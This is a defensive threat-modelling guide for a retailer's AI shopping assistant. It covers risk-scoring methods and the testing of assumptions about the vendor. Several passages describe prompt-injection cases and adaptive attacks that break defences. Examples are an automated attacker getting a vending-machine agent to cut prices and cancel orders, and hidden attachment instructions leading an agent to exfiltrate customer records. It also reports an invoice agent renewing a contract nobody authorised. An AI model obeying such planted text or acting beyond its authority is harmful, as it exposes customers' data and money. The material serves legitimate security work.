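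A live test comes closest to the retailer's case. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI let its automated attacker, GPT-Red, practise in simulation before using it against an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got the machine's agent to cut an item's price to $0.50, list an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order.

The retailer does not know its assistant's model or defences, so it should follow Dehghantanha's advice to operators and assume the model may obey any malicious instruction that reaches it.

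### Two quick worst-case checks

If an injection may succeed, the team needs to know whether the assistant's powers would make it serious. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an external communication channel that could carry the data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can reach it may be able to make it send them private data.

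Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer can restrict whose emails it reads (removing A), keep private data away from it (removing B), or have a person check each draft (controlling C).

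Neither check requires a full diagram, so both are useful for closed systems. The team should count a property as present unless the evidence for its absence would justify excluding a threat. The retailer's assistant reads delivery notes that strangers can write, and the brochure says the assistant uses order records, so the first two parts of the trifecta are present. If the vendor rules out every outgoing channel except email and the customer's browser, the presence of the third part depends on the email switch and A4.

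| Email switch | A4 | Complete trifecta? |
|---|---|---|
| On | True, false or unknown | Yes, unless other software fixes the recipients and blocks outside images |
| Off | False | Yes, through the browser |
| Off | Unknown | Count it as yes |
| Off | True, with probability of at least 0.9 and at least moderate confidence | No |

The assistant is currently in the third row. Turning email on would complete the trifecta even if A4 were true, because A4 covers only the chat window and a customer's mail program has its own rules for loading images. The team also needs the vendor to confirm that the switch disables the email tool and that nobody else can turn it on.

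The Rule of Two is stricter. Even in the last row, the assistant would have property C if it could change orders or pay refunds. If the rule is read literally, saving a note to memory also counts as changing state. In Meta's example of a public travel assistant, a person confirms every booking or payment, and the assistant can't visit web addresses it has constructed itself. A similar design could work for the retailer.

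Passing either check doesn't make a system safe. Willison objects in *New prompt injection papers* that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm without any private data. For example, an assistant that can edit help pages but can't see customer records might publish a false refund policy. Meta counts properties within one session, so a team that can't rule out memory between sessions should also count untrusted text from earlier ones. Meta acknowledges that human approval can fail too, because a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

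Both checks also assume an attacker, but an agent can do damage without one. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a new contract. The retailer's assistant could similarly misread the returns policy and pay an honest customer twice. The inventory's approval column covers this case too, because a check in the payment software can stop a mistaken refund as well as a fraudulent one.

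## Ranking threats that rest on assumptions

The retailer's surface table and tool inventory suggest more threats than the team can deal with at once. To rank them, the team has to judge how likely each attack is to succeed and how much harm it would do. For most of these threats, the likelihood depends on an unchecked assumption.

### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. The attacker needs only one of the steps beneath an OR node, but all of the steps beneath an AND node. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or arrange for a faulty installation. Eavesdropping to learn the combination is an AND node, because the thief must listen in and also get the owner to say it.

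The assessor gives values to the leaves, which are the lowest steps in the tree, and passes them up. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the lowest cost among the steps below it and an AND node takes their sum. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If better pay raised the price of that bribe to $80,000, the thief would turn to threats, which cost $60,000. An assessor can recalculate in the same way when an assumption fails. Schneier also uses trees to list assumptions, such as that nobody could bribe the programmers of an encryption product.

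The leaves of an attack tree need values, which are often missing. Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018) observe in *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* that companies may know how often criminals skim bank cards but not how often they use one particular skimming technique. Their method accepts values at any level of the tree, along with relations such as "skimming is more common than attacks on card holders". It can also find the smallest set of statements that contradict one another. If the retailer's team put the probability of orders being disclosed at no more than 0.1, but assigned 0.3 to one route that is enough on its own to disclose them, the method would detect the contradiction.

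### MATRA step by step

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, combine attack trees with an established American method of risk assessment and apply the result to LLM agents. The assessor works through seven steps:

1. Draw a data-flow diagram and list the assets, such as databases and credentials.
2. Choose the threat sources that have a credible motive and a way in. Accidents count as a source too.
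3. Ask the system's owner how bad it would be to lose each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability, on a scale of low, moderate and high. Each feasible bad outcome becomes an impact scenario, which takes the highest rating given for any threat source.
4. Build a tree for each scenario. Below the impact come the objectives, all of which must succeed, then the techniques for each objective, then the vectors. A vector is a concrete route, such as prompt injection through a support email.
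5. Rate each vector twice. Capability fit compares the attacker's ability with the skill that the vector requires. Residual success likelihood is the remaining chance of success, given the controls in place. A lookup table combines the two.
6. Within each objective, take the highest vector rating, because an attacker will choose the easiest route. Across objectives, take the lowest of these results, because the attacker needs them all.
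7. Look up the resulting likelihood and the impact in a risk matrix.

Step 6 can be written as

L = min over objectives o of (max over vectors v in o of ℓ(v)),

where ℓ(v) is the rating from step 5. The lookup table for that rating is:

| Capability fit | Low remaining chance | Moderate remaining chance | High remaining chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
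| High | Moderate | High | High |

The risk matrix in step 7 is:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very high (9) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| Low | Very low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

An accident has no attacker whose skill can be rated, so the assessor replaces capability fit with the chance that the event happens by itself. The vector's rating cannot be higher than that chance.

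### The OpenClaw case

Van hamme and colleagues try the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, browse the web, send messages and retain information. In their example, a developer who runs an online booking platform gives OpenClaw access to the customer database and lets it answer support email. They find seven assets and nine impact scenarios, eight of them with high impact.

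In one scenario, a customer with little technical skill steals other customers' data by sending a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. OpenClaw reads the attachment, queries the database and sends the records out. The attacker's two objectives, manipulating the model and getting the data out, both rate high. The impact also rates high, which gives a score of 9.

The developer could run OpenClaw's commands in a container, an isolated environment, with no network access, so that no command could upload the records. But the messaging tool runs outside the container, so OpenClaw could still email them. It could also put them in the address of an image in its reply on Telegram, the chat app through which the developer uses it, and they would be sent out when the app automatically fetched the image. Because step 6 takes the highest rating within an objective, the score remains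 9 while either of these channels stays open.

Two further controls reduce it to 3. One restricts who can receive email, and the other removes or rewrites suspicious addresses in replies. The rating for manipulating the model stays high throughout, since reading customers' emails is part of the assistant's job.

Another scenario involves no attacker. The developer asks OpenClaw to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but OpenClaw writes a database command that omits the word "unpaid" and cancels the paid ones too. Customers get false cancellation notices, and the payment software tries to refund them. Van hamme and colleagues rate the chance of such a mistake as moderate and the impact as high, for a score of 6. Restricting OpenClaw to a read-only database account lowers the score to 3.

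The second score depends on a choice in step 3. The impact table rates database corruption as high when an attacker causes it but only moderate when it is accidental. The scenario uses the higher rating. With the rating for accidents, the scores would be 4 and 2. The higher rating is defensible because a refund sent in error costs the same whoever caused it, but a team that copies the method should know that this choice can move a threat into another band.

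The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and the case covers a single agent. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that step 6 can underestimate risk when several moderate routes exist. For example, an attacker who tries three independent routes, each with a 0.3 chance of success, has a 0.66 chance overall, but the rule uses the highest single value, 0.3. They therefore advise assessors to look at all the feasible vectors as well as the easiest one. The rule can also overestimate risk. If an attack requires two independent objectives, each with a 0.5 chance, both succeed only a quarter of the time, but the rule uses the lowest value, 0.5.

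### Scoring a threat twice

The retailer's team can score each threat once with the relevant assumption true and once with it false, and report both results. It can't check the assumptions by reading its vendor's code, whereas anyone can read OpenClaw's code and find out that its messaging tool runs outside the container.

Take the threat that a stranger's gift message gets a customer's orders cancelled, which the team calls T2. (All the retailer's ratings here are invented.) Planting an instruction takes little skill and the team knows of no control that stops it, so the first objective, manipulating the model, rates high. Getting the order tool to make a valid cancellation takes moderate skill, which gives a low-skilled stranger a moderate fit. The remaining chance of success depends on A2(a), the assumption that order lookup is read-only:

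- If A2(a) is false, nothing stops the change. The remaining chance is high, the second objective rates high, and so does the whole attack.
- If A2(a) is true, the database refuses the change. The remaining chance is low, the second objective rates low, and so does the whole attack.

The team gives T2 a moderate impact, because staff can usually restore an order before dispatch. T2 therefore scores 6 or 2.

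When a control blocks a vector completely, the team should overrule the lookup table and enter "low", because the table can still return a higher rating. If the team had decided that a cancellation takes little skill, for example, the table would have combined a high fit with a low remaining chance and returned "moderate", even though the database rejects every attempt.

| Threat | Depends on | Impact | Score if the assumptions hold | Score if they fail |
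|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: one customer's text reaches the model while it serves another | A1 and A3 | High | 3 | 9 |
| T2: a gift message gets orders cancelled | A2(a) | Moderate | 2 | 6 |
| T3: a stranger sees another customer's orders | A2(b) | High | 3 | 9 |
| T4: customer data leaves through the browser | A4 | High | 3 | 9 |
| T5: the assistant invents a returns rule | None | Low | 3 | 3 |

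If the team recorded only the lower score, T4 and T5 would look equally serious. Averaging T4's scores would also hide the uncertainty, because a threat that the team fully understands could score 6 too. A threat with a settled score of 6 needs a control, but the team may first need to ask the vendor about one that could score 3 or 9. Until the vendor answers, the team ranks each threat by its higher score.

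A score of 3 doesn't exclude a threat. MATRA's scale has no zero, so even a threat that an assumption rules out completely gets at least a low likelihood. Dropping a threat from the list is a separate decision with its own threshold.

When a threat depends on several assumptions, scoring it once with all of them true and once with all of them false gives the ends of its range. This works because raising one vector's rating can never lower a maximum or a minimum. The combinations in between can still matter. For example, T1 has two routes, so it scores 9 if either A1 or A3 fails, and confirming only one of them doesn't lower the score.

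Two papers develop finer versions of the same idea. *How hard can it be?* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) lets the assessor enter intervals instead of single values. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) also gives each value in a range a number from 0 to 1 to show how possible it is. The retailer's team would have to invent most of those numbers, so two scores per threat are probably enough for now.

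Nicoletti and colleagues also estimate likelihoods from how often recorded attack campaigns used each technique, which doesn't require knowing how the target works internally. But the records cover only attacks that became public, and they don't show how often a technique succeeds when tried.

### The dispute over multiplying likelihood by impact

Van hamme and colleagues define risk as likelihood times impact, and the numbers in their matrix match the results of scoring low, moderate and high as 1, 2 and 3 and multiplying. Critics object to this practice on two separate grounds.

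Microsoft objects to ranking threats by likelihood multiplied by impact, because a low likelihood shrinks the product and gives a team an excuse to dismiss a severe threat. Its scheme ranks threats by impact alone, so severe ones get attention even when they are rare. Every threat gets a response plan, and likelihood determines what kind. People can handle rare failures case by case, but frequent ones need automatic controls.

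The argument is strongest for services with an enormous number of users. If the retailer's assistant handled 200,000 chats a year, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once in five years. The multiplication also goes wrong partly because people use the chance of failure per chat when they need the number of failures per year. A large service's rare failures no longer look small when counted per year. Ranking by impact alone would also barely separate OpenClaw's nine scenarios, because eight of them are rated high.

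Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that labels such as low, moderate and high form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without fixing the distances between them. Numbers assigned to these labels only stand in for them, so multiplying the numbers has no defined meaning.

Krisper repeats an example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, and the weekly leak would get the higher risk score because each spill is larger. But the more frequent leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

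MATRA's matrix can produce the same kind of error. Suppose the three likelihood labels stand for yearly chances of 1%, 10% and 50%, and the three impact labels for losses of €1,000, €20,000 and €500,000.

| Likelihood and impact | MATRA score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate and moderate | 4 | €2,000 |
| Low and high | 3 | €5,000 |
| High and low | 3 | €500 |

The threat with the largest expected loss doesn't get the highest score, and two threats with the same score have expected losses that differ by a factor of ten.

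*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that these aren't isolated cases. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. When severe hazards are rare and mild ones common, a matrix can do worse than chance. Suppose that frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 counts as high, and that the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it medium. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is high on neither, so the matrix rates it low. But frequency times severity is 0.035 for the first and 0.14 for the second, so the hazard rated low is four times as large.

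Security threats may well follow this pattern, since companies work hardest to prevent the most harmful attacks. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood (*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, 2015). Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), and risks in the matrix's low band differed by a factor of 1,000. But every real infection in the medium band carried a higher risk than those in the low band, and the researchers found a reversal only after they added artificial data points. They conclude that a matrix can inform decisions but shouldn't drive them. The study is only modest evidence, because it is a single test and the researchers chose the severity values by their own judgement, in powers of ten.

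Much of MATRA avoids the objection to doing arithmetic on ordinal scores. Taking the highest or lowest of several labels requires only that the labels have an order, which an ordinal scale provides. The lookup tables are judgements that readers can inspect and dispute. Problems arise when someone treats a 9 as three times a 3, or spends the budget in order of score.

The retailer can therefore use the matrix for a first sort and follow Microsoft in requiring a response plan for every high-impact threat, whatever its score. When the team must choose which of two threats to spend money on, it should estimate both in euros.

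### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

Three of the five threats in the table could score either 3 or 9, so the team still needs a way to decide which assumption to check first. RAND, an American research institute, worked on a similar problem for the US Army. Its method, described in *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), starts with an existing plan and identifies the assumptions that could ruin it. An assumption is important if its failure would force significant changes to the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls the important assumptions "load-bearing". Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable deserve the most attention.

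Dewar illustrates this with a dinner on a restaurant's patio. The assumption that the guest is free on Friday is load-bearing, since there is no dinner without the guest. It is vulnerable if the dinner is a first date but fairly safe if it is for a spouse's birthday.

For each such assumption, the planner then prepares signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. Signposts are events or thresholds that show the assumption is weakening, such as a forecast of rain. Shaping actions are meant to keep the assumption true, such as reserving a table. Hedging actions are preparations in case it fails, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case the planner's breaks down.

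RAND's assumptions are about the future, but A1 to A4 are about how the assistant works now, so "vulnerable" has to mean that the assumption may already be false. A5, that the model changes only after notice, fits RAND's method better. A shift in the assistant's answers to the saved shopping questions would be a signpost, though a more ambiguous one than Dewar and colleagues want.

They also offer a test for whether an action can wait. It can wait if a warning will come early enough to complete it or, when no warning will come, if the team could carry it out quickly after the failure. Otherwise the team should consider acting now. Repeating the injection tests after a change of model might take a few days, so the team can wait for the signpost. Getting the vendor to build a switch that turns off the order tool could take months, so the retailer should ask for it now.

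If the list of assumptions gets too long, Dewar and colleagues would keep those with the highest product of importance and probability of failure. But they advise against shortening the list early. Cold War planners could easily have dropped the possibility that the Soviet threat in Europe would disappear, because it seemed unlikely.

There is little direct evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues say nothing done in the short term can prove the value of a planning method, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers at least one or two load-bearing assumptions that the planners hadn't noticed. In late 2000, for instance, a manufacturer's planners took it for granted that the economy would keep booming, and the market soon turned.

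### What a check on A2 is worth

RAND's method identifies assumptions that matter, but it doesn't show how much to spend on checking them. The team can work that out by comparing the expected cost of its decision with and without the check.

Suppose, with invented figures, that A2 has a 0.2 probability of being false. If it is false, the order tool can change orders, read other customers' orders, or both, and the expected loss is €50,000 if nobody fixes it. For €8,000, the retailer can replace the vendor's database account with one that can only read the logged-in customer's orders. Assume this fix always works.

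Without a check, the team has two choices:

- Leave the account alone, at an expected cost of 0.2 × €50,000 = €10,000.
- Pay for the fix, at a cost of €8,000.

Fixing is cheaper. Now suppose the team can run a perfect check of A2 before deciding. It would then pay €8,000 for the fix only if A2 is false. The expected cost is 0.2 × €8,000 = €1,600, so the check is worth up to €8,000 − €1,600 = €6,400.

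A perfect check is worth €6,400 because it would avoid an unnecessary €8,000 fix in four cases out of five (0.8 × €8,000). This value doesn't depend on the size of the possible loss, as long as the loss is large enough to make fixing the better choice without a check. The team therefore needn't argue about whether the loss would be €50,000 or €500,000.

The value of a check depends on the probability that A2 is false. It is highest at 0.16 (€8,000 ÷ €50,000), where the two choices have the same expected cost without a check.

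| Probability that A2 is false | Best choice without a check | Its expected cost | Expected cost with a perfect check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Leave it | €2,500 | €400 | €2,100 |
| 0.16 | Either | €8,000 | €1,280 | €6,720 |
| 0.2 | Fix it | €8,000 | €1,600 | €6,400 |
| 0.6 | Fix it | €8,000 | €4,800 | €3,200 |

If the team is unsure of its 0.2 estimate and would accept anything from 0.05 to 0.6, a perfect check is still worth at least €2,100. An hour with the database administrator costs far less, although it would settle only A2(a).

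A real check can miss a problem, which leaves the retailer exposed to the loss, or report one that doesn't exist, which leads to an unnecessary fix. Suppose a check detects 90% of real problems and raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases where A2 is true. The chance of an alarm is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the expected cost of fixes is €2,080. The chance of a missed problem is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which adds an expected loss of €1,000. The total is €3,080, and the value of the check falls to €4,920.

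| Share of real problems detected | False alarms | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | €6,400 |
| 90% | 10% | €4,920 |
| 50% | 10% | €1,560 |
| 30% | 10% | €0 |

The check in the last row provides some information, but the team would pay for the fix whatever it found. Even after a clean result, A2 would have a 0.163 probability of being false, slightly above the 0.16 at which fixing becomes the better choice. A salesperson's assurance may be a check of this kind.

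With an imperfect check, the size of the loss matters again. If the loss were €500,000, a clean result from the check that detects 90% of problems would still leave an expected loss of about €13,500, well above the price of the fix. The team should then skip that check and restrict the account. For the most severe threats, the calculation leads to much the same action as Microsoft's advice, as long as the team can afford a fix.

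For T1, the team also has to choose whether to check A1 or A3 first. If the two checks take about the same effort, the team should start with A3, which is more likely to be false. If A3 is false, T1 stays on the list whatever the vendor says about memory, so the team can skip the check on A1. The team would need the second check 60% of the time if it started with A3 and 70% of the time if it started with A1.

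## Testing assumptions and revising the model when one fails

Since the 1970s, some penetration testers have used the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology. As Loscocco and colleagues describe it, testers guess where a system's builders assumed too much, then attack there to test the guess. The retailer's team has an easier start because its register already lists the assumptions, but it still has to choose a suitable check for each.

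| What the assumption concerns | Check | The retailer's example | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting | Configuration review: read the live setting, not a document about it | A4: the rules on image sources and the list of permitted sites | Other software may override the setting |
| A fact that only the owner knows | Written confirmation from someone with direct knowledge | A3: which pages and fields the index copies | The person may be wrong or know only part of the system |
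| A power that software grants or refuses | Permission test: try the forbidden action with the real account | A2(a): use the vendor's database account to change an invented order | Other accounts, and permissions that someone adds later |
| What the assistant does | Authorised behavioural test | A1: plant a detail in one test account and look for it in another | Behaviour that is rare, delayed or triggered by other wording |
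| Something that may change without notice | Continuous monitoring | A5: repeat the saved shopping questions | Changes that the questions don't reveal |

A permission test is stronger evidence than a list of permissions, because the list may omit permissions that a database account inherits from a group. If the database blocks an attempt to cancel an invented order, the team doesn't need to repeat the test 300 times, since ordinary software applies the same rule each time. But the team still has to test every kind of change that A2(a) covers, because an account that can't cancel an order may be able to alter its delivery address.

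In a request for written confirmation, the wording of the question matters most. Someone asked "Can outsiders write to the index?" may think only of accounts and quickly answer "no". The request "Please list every source from which the software copies text" takes longer to answer, but the answer is easier to check.

### What a clean result proves

Behavioural tests need more tries, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing no success in n tries is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

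(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n.

With no success in 300 tries, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1% per try. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who can send a message 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tries without a success.

The tries also have to be independent. Suppose the team sends ten different messages 30 times each, and success depends almost entirely on the wording. The team then has about ten independent observations, not 300, and the bound is 26%. Even a correct bound applies only to the same model, settings, entry point and kind of attack, so 300 failed attempts through chat are no evidence about an instruction in a gift message.

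A test can also find nothing because the attack was badly made. *RAISED* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection using a published tool that improves its attacks by trial and error. In most configurations the tool never found a successful attack to learn from, so the paper does not count its failure as evidence of robustness. The retailer's team can check for this problem by first running its attacks on an undefended model. If they fail there too, their failure against the assistant is very little evidence that it is secure.

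### Attackers who adapt

Many tests of prompt injection use a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can see that an attack failed and change it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of these had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers repeatedly proposed, scored and revised attacks, using automated methods and a contest with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

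These attackers had advantages that the retailer's attackers may lack. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power, chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and, when attacking filters, could see the filter's confidence score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a more limited automated attacker, which didn't know which defence it faced and learned only whether an injection had worked. Even against this attacker, the ten defences often did much worse than fixed tests had suggested.

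| Defence | How it works | Study | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
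| PIGuard, with GPT-4o-mini | Filters out text that looks like an injection | Ma and colleagues | 0% | 28% |

The models in the table are old, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks persists in newer work. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on fixed tests, though on a small model. Kurakin and colleagues' own attacker broke six of 80 scenarios. The only openly available adaptive tool they could reproduce broke two of the same 80. Against Gemini 4 Argon, an attacker broke none of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries, but it broke eight when it could read the model's private reasoning.

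Some defences hold up against adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues looked at five that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, and only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, also withstood the adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that evolved its methods over hundreds of rounds against nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

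The 15,000 tries against that filter weren't independent, because each adaptive attack builds on earlier ones, so the 3/n formula can't be used to put its failure rate below 0.02% (3/15,000). The result is still encouraging, though EchoLeak got past a link filter by using a format the filter didn't recognise.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove it robust. If no injection succeeds in a test, the retailer's team should therefore record the result with the date, the number of tries, the model version (if known) and the kind of attacker. The team can use this result to rank a threat, but to exclude one it should look for a control outside the model.

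### A clean test of A1

The team would have preferred to check A3 first, since A3 is more likely to be false, but that check depends on the vendor's answer. While it waits, it gets the vendor's permission to test A1, the assumption that customers' sessions share no memory. (The test, the dates and the vendor's answer are invented.)

On a Tuesday, a tester uses one account to tell the assistant about a parrot named Bartleby Quince. A colleague then uses another account until Thursday to ask questions that might bring the parrot up. The team estimates that the test has an 80% chance of revealing shared memory between the accounts, if there is any. It expects no false alarms, because the model is very unlikely to invent that name. The assistant never mentions the parrot to the colleague.

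A1 started at 0.7. Of 100 hypothetical assistants, A1 is therefore true in 70, and all 70 pass the test. The other 30 share memory, and the test catches 24 of them and misses six. A clean result thus leaves 76 assistants, of which 70 have no shared memory:

P(A1 given a clean test) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92.

If A1 and A3 are independent, the probability that the team could correctly exclude T1 rises from 0.42 to 0.92 × 0.6, or about 0.55. Without assuming independence, it could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.79. The threshold is 0.9, so T1 stays on the list.

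The 80% chance that the test would detect memory is itself a guess. If the chance were 50%, a clean run would raise the probability of A1 only to 0.82, and at 95% it would raise it to 0.98. Two independent clean runs at 80% would also raise it to 0.98. Repeating the test helps if the second run could catch what the first one missed. But if the assistant took several days to process what customers tell it, a second run the same week would probably miss the memory too.

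### The failure of A3

The vendor's engineer then explains that every Sunday night, the software adds customers' questions to the help-centre index so that the assistant can find similar ones later. This disproves A3, the assumption that only help-centre editors and index engineers can add or change text in the index.

T1 had stayed on the list, but nobody had designed a control against it while it still seemed possible to exclude it. T1 now has a known route. The team searches the register, the threat list and the surface table for "A3" and reopens every entry it finds.

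| Entry | At the start | After the memory test | After the vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: no shared memory | 0.7, low confidence | 0.92, moderate confidence | 0.82, low confidence; reopened |
| A3: only editors and engineers can add text to the index | 0.6, low confidence | 0.6, low confidence | False, according to the vendor's engineer |
| Probability that A1 and A3 both hold | 0.42 if independent | 0.55 if independent | 0 |
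| T1: one customer's text reaches the model while it serves another | Score 3 or 9 | Score 3 or 9 | Score 9; needs a control |
| Instructions that outsiders plant in the index | Depends on A3 | Depends on A3 | Open; needs a control |
| Surface table: who can write to the index | Editors and engineers (A3) | Editors and engineers (A3) | Also anyone using the chat window |

The team also reopens A1 because the answer exposes a weakness in the memory test. The test missed an existing route between customers because the team stopped looking on Thursday and the index changes on Sunday. A similar delay could have hidden a shared memory. The team therefore cuts its estimate of the test's detection rate from 80% to 50%, which lowers A1 to 0.82. A3's failure might also be a reason to trust the vendor less, or a sign that the vendor had no need for a separate shared memory. The team can't tell which,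 so it doesn't adjust A1 further.

T2, the threat that an instruction in a gift message gets a customer's orders cancelled, doesn't cite A3, so the search misses it. But the same instruction could now arrive through the index and affect many customers. The team finds this only by following the new arrow on the diagram from the chat window to the index, and then reconsiders T2's impact rating.

A3 stays in the register, marked false, so later readers can see why the model changed. The retailer asks the vendor to stop indexing customers' questions and to remove the ones already indexed. If the vendor says it has done so, the team records this as a new assumption and tests it with another invented detail, this time waiting until after a Sunday.

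### Following a change through the model

Loscocco and colleagues illustrate the general method with a company that adds wireless access to a closed wired network. Assumption 1 was that the system supports only wired connections. Assumption 2 was that the risks of connecting are acceptable, and it rested on eight narrower assumptions, 2a to 2h. The new design replaces assumption 1 with 1′, which allows both kinds of connection, so the designers must recheck assumption 2 and all eight narrower assumptions.

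Two of the eight assumptions fail. Illegitimate clients may now be able to reach the servers (2a), and outsiders within radio range can read the traffic (2d). To restore 2d, the designers consider encryption, which requires new assumptions about how well they use it.

Loscocco and colleagues point out that an outside transmitter may be able to inject traffic. That would also make assumption 2c, that all internal traffic comes from the company's own systems, false, but they don't list it among the failures. Although their list is only an illustration, it shows how easily a reviewer can stop after finding the obvious failures.

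Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL*, a security consultancy's advice to its clients, makes this kind of review routine. During development, a team keeps a short core of the threat model up to date: the trust zones, the threat actors, the connections between zones and the security assumptions. For each significant change, someone checks whether it adds a component, a zone, an actor or a connection across a boundary. For each new connection, they also ask whether it violates an assumption, which threat actors could use it and what those actors would gain. Trail of Bits suggests requiring a threat model update before developers merge a major change into the code.

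The retailer can do this for its own database and website, but it doesn't see the vendor's code changes, so it has to get the vendor to announce them or watch for their effects.

### What should reopen the model

| Trigger | How the retailer might notice | What to reopen first |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Release notes, a new switch in the console, an unfamiliar action in the logs | The tool inventory and the worst-case checks |
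| A new data source | The vendor's notice, or answers containing text from an unexpected place | The surface table and any entry about who can write to the source |
| A new permission | An alert when someone changes the vendor's database account | A2 |
| A silent model change | A shift in the answers to the saved questions | A5 and every behavioural test result |
| A tool description altered after approval | A comparison with the approved copy | The tool's inventory row and tests that involved it |
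| An incident, here or at another company | Logs, customers' complaints, news, the vendor's notice | The assumption that failed, and similar ones |

These triggers can require different amounts of work. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes graduated rules for model providers. A large change in capability or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a changed component, such as a system prompt or filter, would require an entry in a public log. The paper's numerical thresholds are only illustrative. The retailer could similarly repeat all its injection tests after a change of model and review a single row after a change to one tool.

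### Model changes without notice

Assumption A5 is that the model changes only after the retailer receives notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often such an assumption fails. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which programs call a model) at 10 providers for more than four months. Each hour they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token of output, along with the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible token. These numbers fluctuate even when nobody changes anything, so the researchers counted only shifts far outside an endpoint's normal range.

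Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, where they followed 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two wouldn't share details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

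The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and nobody confirmed the 37 cases, so some may have had no effect on security. Still, the rate is high enough that the retailer shouldn't give A5 a high probability without evidence about its own provider.

Hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, so the vendor can easily afford it. But it requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. The retailer sees only the assistant's replies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only replies, which it compares with a baseline collected earlier. The saved shopping questions are a cruder version of this method.

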